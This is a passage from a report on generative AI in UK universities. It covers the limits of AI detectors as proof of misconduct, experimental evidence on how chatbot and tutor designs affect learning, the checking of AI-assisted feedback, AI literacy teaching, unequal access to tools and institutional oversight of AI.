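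Comparisons with earlier work are also useful only if the student can respond to them. An autistic student appealed against a mark of zero, explaining that the same software had flagged a previous essay, which the university had accepted as their own work. The panel had compared the new essay with others but had not shown the student all of them. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university cleared the student when it reconsidered the case.

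The OIA published these five cases for the lessons they offer, so they don't show that most findings against students are unfair. An upheld complaint usually means that the process was poor, and the student may still have cheated. Across all subjects, 20% of the complaints closed in 2025 ended in the student's favour or in a settlement, according to the OIA's *Annual Report 2025*. The OIA has not seen rapid growth in AI cases, but it suspects that students who receive a light penalty are less likely to complain, so the low numbers don't show that mistakes are rare.

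### Whether a flag is enough proof

The institution has to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to have happened, and the student doesn't have to disprove it. The OIA's *Academic misconduct* tips add that evidence must support the finding, and that believing something is likely to have happened isn't enough.

A flag does not meet this standard by itself. In the first example above, ten out of eleven flagged students had used AI, which is far more than half. But calculating that figure requires knowing that AI wrote 200 of the essays, which a real university wouldn't know. The figure also describes the flagged students as a group and includes nothing specific to the student whose case the panel is hearing. A university that punished every flagged student in the example would knowingly punish 16 innocent people, none of whom could examine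 the reason for the flag.

The panel therefore needs evidence about the particular student, and more of it when the consequences are serious. The University of Adelaide's *Determining The Outcome* calls for "highly probative evidence" before a finding of serious misconduct. If the student has plausible drafts and can explain how the argument developed, a high score should not outweigh that evidence. A lack of drafts proves little on its own, because some people write over the same file until they finish.

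### The case for keeping a detector

In McVitty's summary, the new report treats AI detection as a "dead-end strategy", but some universities still see a use for it. Melbourne argues that critics often base their objections on poor free tools and wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. A detector used as one signal among several could prompt a marker to look again at an essay.

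There are other arguments for using detectors. Without one, suspicion depends on markers' instincts, which may be just as biased as a detector and are harder to measure. One student in IHE's focus group faced questions because their natural style resembled AI's. Students also told the QAA that they wanted effective deterrents. QAA reviewers have generally accepted universities' decisions to use or avoid detectors, provided the wider approach was coherent.

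A detector score can do harm before any finding of misconduct, even when it is treated only as a signal. Students who fear false accusations told the QAA that they knew people who added mistakes to make their work look human. A marker who has seen a score of 90% may find it hard to read the essay with an open mind. Detectors are most likely to catch people who paste in AI text unchanged and to miss those who disguise it carefully.

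Following up flags also takes a lot of staff time. If each of the 176 cases in the example took three hours, the total would be 528 staff hours. Giving all 1,000 students a 15-minute viva with two examiners would take less time, at 500 staff hours, and would provide direct evidence of what each student knew.

On balance, most departments would do better to spend their time on secure assessment than on detectors. A department that keeps a detector should first test it on essays written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, including plenty by second-language writers. Almost any flag on those essays is a false positive. If the detector flags none of 500 old essays, its true false-positive rate for similar work is probably below about 0.6%. The test may make Turnitin's detector look more accurate than it is, because Turnitin trained it partly on its own archive of student writing, which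 could include the same essays.

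## Using AI in study, teaching and feedback

A student can follow every rule on AI and still learn less because of it, while another learns more. The OfS and Advance HE attribute the difference to how students use it. McVitty describes the choice as using AI to support thinking or to replace it.

This position is hard to disagree with because almost any result would fit it. To act on it, a lecturer needs to know which uses help, which do harm and how large the effects are. Experiments have begun to answer those questions.

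### What students do with AI

According to the OfS and Advance HE, students use AI to explain difficult concepts, summarise long documents, write practice questions and revise. In HEPI's 2026 survey, the most common uses included explaining, summarising and structuring ideas. Fewer students than in 2025 said they used AI to generate text directly, but HEPI thinks they may have moved to more specialised tools rather than relying less on AI.

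The same student can use AI well at one time and badly at another. One student told the researchers that AI had improved their learning "in everything significantly", but that it was very easy to get a summary of several articles instead of reading them. Jisc's *Student perceptions of AI 2025* (2025), which drew on discussions with 173 students in further and higher education, reported that some had noticed the quality of their work gradually decline as they relied on AI more.

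Deadlines add to the pressure some students feel to use AI against their own judgement. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the temptation was greatest when they feared missing a deadline, according to a committee report (MIT, 2026). If three essays are due on the same Friday, moving one of the deadlines might help more than advice to "use AI critically".

Students' use of AI also seems to differ by background. In a survey analysis by Wonkhe (2026), among students who used AI, 17% of those from poorer backgrounds did so mainly to understand concepts or materials, compared with 32% of better-off students. Two-thirds of students from private or grammar schools agreed that AI helped them learn more effectively, compared with 34% of those from state schools and further education colleges. These gaps may reflect differences in paid work, choice of subject or earlier advice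 about AI. A university that leaves students to work out good habits alone may widen the differences they arrived with.

### Disabled students and second-language speakers

The OfS and Advance HE think AI may particularly benefit students who are disabled or neurodivergent, or whose first language isn't English. Fleming and Harrison-Graves say it can break down barriers to access, and that many students valued how easily they could ask questions and test ideas. A student with ADHD might ask AI to split a project into steps. Someone who struggles to follow a fast lecture in English can ask about an unfamiliar phrase repeatedly without embarrassment.

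The evidence for these benefits is mostly students' accounts of their own experience, so we can say only that AI may bring them. It also helps to distinguish the barrier from what the student is trying to learn. Software that reads a journal article aloud to a dyslexic biology student removes a barrier and leaves the student to work out the argument. An AI summary also removes the barrier, but it leaves the student much less of the argument to work out. Translating a difficult sentence helps an overseas engineering student understand the engineering, but on a French degree, translation may be what the student is there to learn.

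Second-language speakers may also find it harder to notice when AI has misread a text, because they have to check it against the text they found difficult. *From tool to scaffold* describes a writing course for Saudi learners of English that addressed this problem. Students logged their AI use, followed set routines for verifying the output and learned to regulate their use. They reported relying on AI moderately and checking its output a lot. These are self-reports from a closely structured course, and the article warns that AI may help less, or even do harm, where students have little structure or are weak at evaluating what they read.

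### How cognitive offloading works

Suppose an economics student has to read three studies of minimum wages and write 800 words on whether they cost jobs. Nobody needs the essay. The lecturer sets it because, to write it, a student has to:

1. work out what each study claims and what evidence supports it
2. notice that two of them disagree and look for the reason
3. decide which is more convincing
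4. put the argument into words, which usually exposes something the student hasn't understood
5. go back to the reading and sort it out.

If AI summarises the studies, the student skips the first step and probably the second, since a short summary often leaves out the details that explain a disagreement. If AI writes the essay, the student skips all five. They will remember less, because people tend to remember what they have worked on, and they won't discover what they don't understand. The lecturer's comments are wasted because they address AI's mistakes rather than the student's.

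Offloading a step to a tool does no harm when the task wasn't meant to teach that step. A physics student who uses a calculator for long division still learns what the course set out to teach. Similarly, an economics student could let AI format the references and still do all the thinking the lecturer wanted. Lecturers therefore need to decide which steps a task is meant to teach before they decide what AI may do, and to tell students what they've decided.

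### Three experiments from 2025

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a study of nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised, then took a test without help. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints without revealing answers.

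The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the unaided test, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, and they didn't realise they had learned less. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI. The tutor's guardrails largely prevented the harm but didn't produce a clear gain.

The experiment can't show which guardrail mattered. The tutor withheld answers, and teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes, while the plain chatbot often got the problems wrong. A current model would make far fewer errors in school mathematics, but it would also be better at doing the pupils' work for them.

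*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable result from Harvard. Each of 194 physics students took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class, where students worked through problems together with help from staff. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI tutor, so the gain with AI was more than twice as large. Students also typically spent less time on the AI lesson.

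Active learning is a demanding comparison, because it usually works better than a lecture. But unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor had step-by-step solutions written by staff and instructions to reveal one step at a time. Students at home could also go at their own pace, which might have helped even without AI. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure what students remembered a month later.

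The third experiment got more publicity than the other two, despite much weaker evidence. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

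The failure to quote is a striking sign of how little attention some participants had paid. The brain recordings are harder to interpret, because someone who does less of the writing will show less of the brain activity that goes with it. Kosmyna and colleagues didn't test whether participants had learned a subject. Headlines such as *MIT and Oxford warn*, which raised the possibility of "cognitive atrophy", went well beyond what the experiment could establish.

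### The 2026 trials

The most useful trial for universities is *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In it, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an ordinary chatbot. Everyone then took a test without AI, and almost everyone returned about a week later for another test and essay, again without AI.

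Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher a week later. In standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely marks spread around the average, the gains were 0.28 and 0.21. On a module where marks have an SD of 12, a gain of 0.21 SD would be about two and a half marks.

There is reason for some caution about both results. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules of the test a week later, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one on that test would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

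The results also differed by type of use. About 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and they were still 0.24 SD ahead of the no-AI group on the second test. Another 9% had AI do the work, and their first essays were 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were slightly worse. That fits the position of the OfS and Advance HE very well, but 9% of the AI users is only about seven people, and they chose to use it that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

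The fixed time limit also matters, because students at Middlebury couldn't use AI to finish early and do something else, as a student with a take-home essay can. Contractor and Reyes don't think their findings mean that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

Other trials in 2026 tested purpose-built tutors. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial with 770 high school students learning to program. All of them had an AI tutor. For some students, the tutor chose each practice problem based on how they were doing, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence. The personalised sequence raised end-of-semester exam scores by 0.15 SD without extra teaching time, apparently because students engaged more with the problems. An end-of-semester exam tests lasting knowledge much better than a quiz after one lesson.

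*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The gains with AI and human tutors were equivalent, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than 0.25 standard deviations (SD). That margin is quite wide, since Contractor and Reyes found an average effect of 0.19 SD across 14 other studies of AI and learning. A tutor could be worse by that much and still count as equivalent.

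### "Cognitive surrender"

MIT's committee warned in its August 2026 report that getting the right answer from a chatbot can create an "illusion of learning", and that students may fall into "cognitive surrender", turning to AI at the first hint of difficulty. The committee took "cognitive surrender" from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which uses it to mean adopting AI's answer with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from offloading, by which they mean deliberately handing over a specific task, as with a calculator. The OfS and Advance HE use "offloading" for both.

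Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is usually wrong. Some participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no AI. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them how they had done.

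The puzzle results are good evidence that people accept wrong answers from AI that they could have avoided by themselves, but they don't measure learning, because the participants didn't study a course or take a later test. MIT's broader warning that overreliance weakens memory and mastery draws on what the committee calls "early signals". The Turkish experiment supports that warning more directly than the puzzles do.

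### What separates helpful designs from harmful ones

Comparing students who chose to use AI differently can't settle what caused the difference. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that avoid this problem, because researchers gave people the same AI tool and randomly varied how they were steered to use it:

| What the researchers added | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI to withhold answers (Turkish school) | +0.18 SD |
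| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Written guidance for students | +0.22 SD |
| Written guidance, in another experiment | No gain, though students pasted in fewer questions |
| A tutor that guided students through the work | No clear difference from ChatGPT |

Four of the six additions helped. Written guidance worked once and failed once, so a page of advice in the module handbook isn't a reliable safeguard. This fits Wonkhe's conclusion that assessment design, more than AI policy, determines whether students use AI to learn or to produce work.

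In the helpful designs, students still do the step that the task was meant to teach, and AI responds to their attempt with a hint or an explanation. The tool has reliable material to work from and doesn't greatly shorten the work. In a study of Chinese secondary pupils that Contractor and Reyes cite, the drop in exam scores among AI users was concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other pupils did just as well in the exam.

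The choice of subject or AI model may matter less than the design of the exercise. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined results from many studies and found no significant difference between disciplines, types of task or versions of ChatGPT. It could have missed small differences, and today's models are much more capable than the ones it covered. Still, it gives departments little reason to expect that a better model will make up for a badly designed exercise.

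### AI in lecturers' own work

Fleming and Harrison-Graves heard from staff using AI in subjects ranging from medicine to photography. At MIT, an instructor gave trainee mediators AI coaches to practise with. Many students had found it awkward to practise speaking in front of others. With the coaches they no longer had to, and they practised more. Like the best tutoring systems, the coaches gave students useful extra practice.

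Using AI to write slides and handouts is riskier than it looks, because a lecturer who misses an error passes it on to the whole class. Students also resent lecturers who seem to make less effort than students have to. MIT students were increasingly frustrated by instructors who used AI for grading, setting assignments and giving feedback.

In November 2025 the Guardian reported that students on a coding module at the University of Staffordshire had challenged the heavy use of AI-generated slides and an artificial voice in their teaching. In one recording the voice briefly took on a Spanish accent. The students pointed out that they would face misconduct proceedings if they submitted AI-generated work. The university said it had maintained academic standards, but the students had lost confidence in the course.

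The Office for Students (OfS) and Advance HE advise checking such materials and telling students where staff used AI. This advice follows up a question the OfS asked institutions in 2025 about how they built trust through openness. A useful notice is short and specific, for example: "AI drafted this week's ten practice questions, and Dr Shah checked the answers. Please report any mistakes." A general statement that "staff may use AI" is not useful to students. Poor slides are still unacceptable when staff disclose that they used AI.

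Feedback needs more care because it is about one person's work. OCA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* (2026) allows the college's staff to use AI to plan learning activities and reword feedback, but lists automated grading among the uses that may be high risk. The *AI Practitioner Guide* from ASIC, an accreditation body, advises that a qualified person should review all AI-assisted feedback, adapt it to the student and approve it before the student sees it.

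Proper review limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a tutor takes ten minutes to read and comment on each of 200 essays of 1,500 words. Reading alone takes six minutes at a normal speed. If AI drafts the comments and the tutor spends two minutes correcting them, each essay takes eight minutes and the tutor saves about seven hours in total. A tutor who skipped the reading could save 27 hours, but couldn't tell whether the comments left out the main problem.

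### Checklist for a lecturer adding AI to a module

- Write down the thinking that each task should make students do. Let AI help around those steps, and tell students which ones they must do themselves.
- Ask for an attempt first. In statistics, for instance, students could submit their own calculation and get a hint about the first wrong step.
- Give the tool your own solutions and a list of common mistakes. Test it with wrong answers as well as right ones, and try asking it to just give you the answer.
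- Set a short unaided question on the same material a week or two later. It needn't carry marks.
- Keep some work in person. MIT's committee wants a regular social component in every subject, having seen students come to office hours less often.
- Make sure every student can use the tool free of charge, and offer another route to anyone who can't or won't use it.
- Say where you used AI in your own materials, and correct reported errors for the whole class.

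The clearest sign of trouble is a rise in practice scores while unaided scores stay flat or fall. Lecturers should also worry if students finish in a fraction of the expected time, mostly ask the tool for answers, or give the same wrong explanation as several others. Asking students whether AI helped is not enough. At Middlebury, students without access to AI guessed it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

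### Checklist for a manager checking AI-assisted feedback

- Find out which modules use AI for feedback and what it does there. Correcting a tutor's spelling needs much less checking than drafting the comments.
- Take a random sample of student work and read each piece before looking at the feedback. Note its main strength and its main weakness, then see whether the comments mention them.
- Check that a named member of staff read the work, approved the comments and decided the mark.
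- Try attaching each comment to a different student's essay. If it fits equally well, it is too general.
- Look for advice that the student could act on in the next piece of work.
- Compare the feedback that different groups receive. Second-language writers may be getting corrections to their grammar while others get comments on their argument.
- Ask a few students whether they knew that staff had used AI, and what they changed because of the feedback.

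Small samples can miss serious errors. If one comment in ten is seriously wrong, a manager who checks ten pieces of work has about a one in three chance of seeing none of the errors. Checking 30 cuts that chance to about 4%.

Something is probably wrong if tutors approve dozens of AI feedback drafts without changing a word, or return feedback faster than anyone could read the essays. Other signs are praise that doesn't match a low mark, comments on a section the student never wrote, and tutors who can't explain their own feedback when a student asks.

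## Teaching students and staff to use AI well

A lecturer can build an AI tutor that withholds answers. But students do most of their work with tools that nobody on the course designed, so they have to judge whether to use AI and whether to believe it. The OfS and Advance HE call this AI literacy, and their definition also covers students' later working and personal lives.

### Five parts to teach and test

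The definition is too broad to teach from, and there is no agreed syllabus. The Royal Society's *Education in the age of AI*, which is about schools, reports agreement that something must be done, but not on which skills to teach or how. The US Department of Labor has a usable list, which Alliant International University's *AI Literacy* summarises: understand the principles, explore uses, direct the tools, evaluate what they produce and use them responsibly. The list has no heading for deciding not to use AI. That decision matters a lot at a university, where the purpose of many tasks is the effort of doing them.

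A course team could work from these five parts:

| Part | What students learn | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| How the tools work and fail | A chatbot can be fluent and wrong, and may agree with a user who is mistaken | Give it the same weak argument twice, once as your own and once as a rival's, and explain any difference in the replies |
| Checking output | Trace claims to their sources, redo calculations, look for what is missing | Find the errors in a 300-word AI answer in 20 minutes |
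| Deciding when not to use AI | Which steps of a task teach something, and which decisions a person must answer for | Take five tasks from the course and explain where AI would defeat the purpose |
| Ethics and data | What they may upload, and when to tell people they used AI | Decide which of six files could go into a public chatbot |
| Uses in the subject or industry | What people in the field do with AI and how they check it | A supervised task like the medical one below |

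Prompting, the skill of writing instructions for AI, fits in the first row. University staff at Jisc's *January HE AI community meetup* (2026) said that even experienced users underestimate how much structure and context change the output. Some also valued prompt training because it showed colleagues where the tools produce plausible but incorrect answers. Knowing where the tools go wrong will probably stay useful for longer than any particular way of wording a request.

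### How much students already know

In HEPI's 2026 survey, 68% of students said that understanding and using generative AI was essential to thrive in today's world, but only 48% said their teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their careers. This second figure was 26% in the arts and humanities and between 44% and 53% in the other subject groups. A year earlier, according to Smart Thinking's summary, 36% had received support from their institution to develop AI skills. HEPI asked that question differently, so the two results can't be used to measure how much support has grown.

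Universities can also encourage students to use AI without teaching them how. In HEPI's survey, students at the research-intensive Russell Group universities were the most likely to say their institution encouraged them to use AI (39%). But a separate survey of more than 1,000 undergraduates, reported in Times Higher Education's *Students report little AI teaching on Russell Group courses* (2026), found that these universities did worse than others at preparing students for AI at work.

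The best evidence on new students comes from a national questionnaire that more than 5,500 people completed in September 2025, before starting degrees at 15 English institutions. *What incoming students actually know about AI*, by Rose Luckin, a UCL professor who works on the project, reports that 60.6% had used generative AI and 39% had no experience of it. The share of users ranged from 77.8% in mathematical sciences to 36.8% in language and area studies.

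HEPI polled students only three months later and found that 95% used AI, a much higher figure. Both figures can be right, because HEPI polled students in every year of study and its list of uses included automatic captions and Google Translate, which a new student might not think of as generative AI. Many students also start using AI once they have essays to write.

Neither survey tested what students could do. Among the entrants who had used AI, 48% had tried only one or two applications, while 18% already relied on it for drafting or rewriting. An induction session therefore has to serve both complete beginners and people who need to break a habit. Of the users, 97.4% knew ChatGPT, but fewer than 15% knew Claude. Luckin thinks students who know one tool uncritically are dependent on it, and would like universities to introduce them to other tools and to the ways these tools fail. A department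 that wants to know what its own students can do could give them the 20-minute error-finding test in their first week.

### What employers say they want

Fleming and Harrison-Graves report that the students who wanted their institutions to teach them AI skills based this on what they "believed employers would expect". Wonkhe's *Preparing students for the world of work means embracing an AI-positive culture* cites a survey of 500 business leaders in the US and UK, more than two-thirds of whom considered AI literacy essential for day-to-day work. The leaders wanted foundation skills, such as prompting and spotting where AI could help, more than advanced ones, such as building AI systems.

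The preference for foundation skills is useful to a course team because it suggests that most degrees don't need a module on machine learning. The two-thirds figure is less useful, because business leaders can call a skill essential without committing to hire for it. Their answer doesn't show whether they would choose a graduate with that skill over one with a better degree. Some of the strongest warnings also come from companies with a commercial interest. Pearson's *AI Readiness* (2026), which describes a bridge between higher education and work "under such strain", has forewords from Pearson, which sells courses, and from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

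Job advertisements, selection tests and starting salaries would be better evidence, because they show what employers do. A course team can also ask ten employers who take its placement students to describe a task a new graduate did with AI last month and how someone checked the work. The answers may be unrepresentative, but they will be specific enough to use in teaching.

### Where to put it in a degree

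An optional online course is the cheapest choice and the easiest to update, but it reaches only those who choose to take it. UKSG's *UWTSD Birmingham and Generative AI* describes how library staff at the University of Wales Trinity Saint David's Birmingham campus support students partly through a self-paced information skills programme, which began during the Covid pandemic. In a case study published by the QAA, a significant proportion of people who took the introductory sessions of an optional AI programme continued to the rest, despite little promotion. But most came as individuals, and few lecturers booked a session for a whole cohort.

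*Every student needs a minimum AI requirement* (Lima do Nascimento, 2026) predicts that optional workshops will attract the students who are already best served. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 new students have never used AI. If 40% of the experienced students and 15% of the beginners sign up for an optional course, it has 300 participants and looks like a success, but 340 beginners have missed it.

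A compulsory unit in the first term avoids that problem. Lima do Nascimento, a mathematics teacher, would guarantee every student four things by the end of that term: free access to any tool the course requires or rewards, teaching on verification and data protection in their own discipline, practice for little or no credit before an assessment, and clear rules with human review of suspected misuse. HEPI and Luckin also want everyone's induction to cover AI. However, first-term students don't yet know enough of their subject to catch a subtle mistake, and they may have forgotten the unit by the time they start a dissertation.

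Teaching AI use within ordinary modules lets students learn it alongside their subject. At Aston University, students must pass training in four "Power Skills", one of which is AI and digital skills. Course leaders decide how to deliver it within each degree, and the curriculum includes the history of AI and reflective tasks for each discipline. HEPI presents this as a case study and gives no results. The risk is poor coordination, since six lecturers might each explain invented references while nobody covers patient data. HEPI's *It’s time we moved the generative AI conversation on* (2025) argues for planning across the whole programme for this reason.

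A sensible combination would be four compulsory hours in the first term, then one six-hour task a year in a module that everyone takes, with optional sessions for people who want more. Over a three-year degree, the compulsory part would take 22 hours, or 0.6% of the roughly 3,600 hours of study that a bachelor's degree in England normally involves.

Whichever approach a university chooses, it should measure what students can do. Participants in the QAA's case study reported greater confidence and awareness, but confidence can be a bad sign, as in the medical study below. A department could randomly assign half its seminar groups to take the unit in October and the other half in January, and give everyone the same checking test in December.

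### A worked example from medicine

HEPI describes a study in which researchers at Queen Mary University of London and three universities abroad gave medical students virtual patients to diagnose. One group had only the cases, a second also had feedback from lecturers, a third had an AI diagnostic tool without feedback, and the fourth had the tool with feedback from both the AI and lecturers. The students who combined AI with human feedback did best, while those who had AI alone scored lowest and were the most confident.

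A medical school could turn that result into an assessed task. The learning outcome might be "Students can evaluate an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses and justify what they would do next." In an invented case, a 67-year-old smoker with high blood pressure has sudden pain in his side and back, and fainted on the way to hospital. The lecturer gives a chatbot a summary that omits the fainting, the smoking and the blood pressure, and saves an answer that ranks a kidney stone first. The full notes suggest a more dangerous condition, a ruptured aneurysm in the aorta, the body's main artery.

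Students do the task under supervision:

| Stage | What the student does | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes without AI | Reads the full notes and lists possible diagnoses in order of urgency | 5 |
| 15 minutes with the saved answer and the summary that produced it | Accepts, rejects or changes each suggestion, giving reasons from the notes | 10 |
| 5 minutes with an examiner | Responds to a new finding: an ultrasound scan shows an aorta of normal width | 5 |

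Students earn marks for their reasons, so a student who writes "the summary left out the fainting, which makes a ruptured aneurysm much more likely" earns them and one who writes "AI can't be trusted with diagnosis" doesn't, even though both would send the patient for an urgent scan. When the scan comes back normal, a good student moves the aneurysm down the list of possible diagnoses and reconsiders the kidney stone. This marking follows Lima do Nascimento's test of success, which is whether students can explain why they accepted, rejected or modified what the AI produced. It also resembles the "verifiable judgment" that Villena wants universities to assess, in which a student finds where the AI's reasoning fails, builds a better argument and defends it under questioning.

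About half the cases in the question bank should come with a sound AI answer. Otherwise students will learn to reject every AI answer, which takes no more judgement than accepting every one. Questioning 200 students would take one examiner about 17 hours.

The same structure works in other subjects. Jisc's *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025) describes fashion tutors guiding students to use AI for trend research, and music staff using it to generate drum patterns. A fashion tutor could give students an AI-generated trend report and last season's sales figures, and ask them to decide which predicted trends to design for.

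### Training staff

Much of the training universities offer staff is optional, and McVitty's summary of the OfS and Advance HE report describes take-up of support as variable. One obvious reason is lack of time. A lecturer with 150 essays to mark will postpone a workshop that has no deadline, which is why HEPI recommends giving staff time to develop their skills as well as access to training. McVitty also notes that some staff are sceptical of AI or resist it. The training also dates quickly. A lecturer who saw a chatbot demonstrated in 2024 saw a product that has since changed, and may doubt that the next session will be more useful.

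Formal courses can put people off. Times Higher Education's *Why your AI training programme won’t create an AI-literate university* argues that staff hold back if they think they need a certificate before they start, and that they take up AI faster where institutions treat early, imperfect use as legitimate. It recommends a one-page set of principles on matters such as disclosure, accuracy and student data. This is an opinion, and it probably applies best to staff who are already curious. But it fits Jisc's finding that staff learn by trying out prompts, comparing notes in informal groups and testing AI detectors to see where they fail.

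Ready-made material seems to reach more staff than invitations do. In the QAA's case study, few teams booked sessions, but many staff used the programme's open workbook in their own teaching, which saved them work. Aston has an introductory "AI 101" course for all staff. It also invited people to pitch ideas to its leaders for funding, and three of the five winning projects involved AI. In HEPI's *AI and the Future of Universities* (2025), Kay and Owen propose checking what people in each role can already do, building AI into continuing professional development and supporting the staff who lead on teaching with AI.

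A small part of the training should be compulsory, because some mistakes harm other people. Half an hour is enough to teach every lecturer the institution's rules and that they must not upload students' work to an outside service without consent. The whole university in the QAA's case study adopted that message about consent.

For the rest, the best session may be the department's yearly test of its own assignments against a current model. Sceptics can look for failures, which the department needs to know about anyway, and the material is always up to date. If each of 40 academics gets six hours a year for this and follow-up work, the total is 240 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. That time belongs in the workload plan, because otherwise staff would have to train in their evenings, and they may not do it.

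### Unequal access to tools

Students from better-off homes are more likely to use some AI tools. In HEPI's survey, 59% of students from households in social grades A, B and C1 had used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those in grades C2, D and E. For coding and for data analysis, the figures were around 20% and 13%. HEPI doubts that cost is always the reason, since ChatGPT has a free version. Still, 17% of students said that expensive tools made them less likely to use AI for their studies. A subscription at £20 a month would cost £180 over a nine-month academic year.

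Institutions have responded by providing AI tools. The share of students who said their institution did so rose from 9% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 38% in 2026, though 50% thought it should. Some of the 38% may have been counting the free version of ChatGPT or the basic Copilot that comes with Microsoft Office. The University of Kent went further and gave all its staff and students ChatGPT Edu in early 2026, Academic Jobs reported. Kent's head of AI, Phil Anthony, thinks providing the tool is not enough without hands-on teaching.

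Several other universities have made similar commitments, but Times Higher Education's *Caution urged over blanket roll-out of AI to staff and students* (2026) quotes an expert who wants a more nuanced approach. A licence for everyone is the simplest way to remove the advantage of paying, and it lets an institution choose a tool with better data protection, but the institution also pays for many people who will barely use it. Lecturers can act before that decision is made by designing the task so that a free model is good enough, handing out saved AI output as in the medical example, or holding the session in a computer room where everyone has the same tool.

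Lima do Nascimento would treat differences in AI skill, as well as access, as a matter of equal opportunity. English institutions already write access and participation plans, which identify risks to disadvantaged students and set out how the institution will address them. A university could check whether students' ability to question AI varies by background, disability or entry route, and include a remedy in the plan if it does. It would need to test this skill rather than count logins, because students can use AI every day without questioning its answers.

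### Whether the skills will last

One objection to teaching AI skills is that they go out of date too quickly to deserve space in a degree, and that students would do better to spend the time on their subject. A student who started in autumn 2023 and learned elaborate prompts for that year's ChatGPT had little use for them by graduation in 2026. Nobody knows which tools today's first-years will use at work, but anatomy and contract law will change much less than the tools will.

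The objection applies to prompts, menus and product names, and a course made up of those isn't worth making compulsory. It applies less to checking AI's answers and deciding when not to use it, because these skills don't depend on one product. As models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones become harder to spot and people have less reason to look for them, but the doctor or engineer who acts on an answer is still responsible for it.

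Students also need subject knowledge to check AI's work. In the medical task, a student who has never heard of an aortic aneurysm can't notice that the AI ranked it too low, however well they understand chatbots. That supports Dunbar-Morris's case for teaching students to think without AI as well as with it, and HEPI wants universities to keep teaching skills such as essay writing to students who already rely on AI. If there is room for only one more hour of teaching in the first year, it should probably go to the subject. By the final year, students know enough to catch plausible mistakes, so checking AI's work is also a way to study the subject.

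## Managing AI across the institution

A lecturer can redesign a module without waiting for the university to agree a strategy. Fleming and Harrison-Graves wrote that innovation had come mainly from experiments by individual staff and departments, with "big gaps in engagement with key questions at the institutional level", including on assessment.

Some problems can't be solved by one department alone. If three departments each buy a different feedback tool, the university has to pay three suppliers and check three contracts. A head of department can't decide whether the admissions office may use AI to sort applications, or find out how much of the work in a joint degree AI could complete in modules taught by another department.

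Bobula (2026) gives a rather different account in *AI strategy has the wrong address*. Bobula, who teaches accounting at the University of the West of England, says that most universities have an AI strategy or are writing one, and that almost all of it consists of principles, goals and generic guidance for the whole institution. Both accounts can be right, because a university can publish six principles on responsible AI without knowing which of its final-year assignments a chatbot can pass.

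### Anglia Ruskin's Oversight Group and Hub

Fleming and Harrison-Graves named one exception, Anglia Ruskin University (ARU), which has launched an AI Oversight Group and an AI Hub. According to ARU, these will coordinate its AI policy, standards, delivery and risk appetite (how much risk it will accept in return for the benefits). The Hub also looks ahead to changes in technology and regulation. ARU promises bias tests, audit trails, a public Responsible AI Impact Report and data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation works out, before using a system, how it could harm people through their data.

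ARU's published vision doesn't list the Oversight Group's members or explain how the Group and the Hub divide the work. It also doesn't specify whether the Group can stop a purchase or make a department change an assessment.

The vision also gives no results. Only two of its six measures of success set a level that an outsider could check. One is that all students graduate with basic AI literacy, and the other is that 80% of staff have training in AI tools relevant to their jobs. Neither has a deadline. The impact report could provide better evidence, especially if it covers projects that failed.

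Other universities have published more about who is in charge of AI. The University of Manchester's *Transformation programme* names Professor Chris Taylor as chair of the group that oversees the university's whole response to AI. A separate group with two chairs directs the use of AI in professional services, the administrative and support departments. The groups include students and people responsible for information governance. The University of Kent's *The Hidden Work Behind Institutional AI Adoption* describes a policy group of senior staff, supported by working groups on different parts of the work.

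### The report's prompts and Jisc's framework

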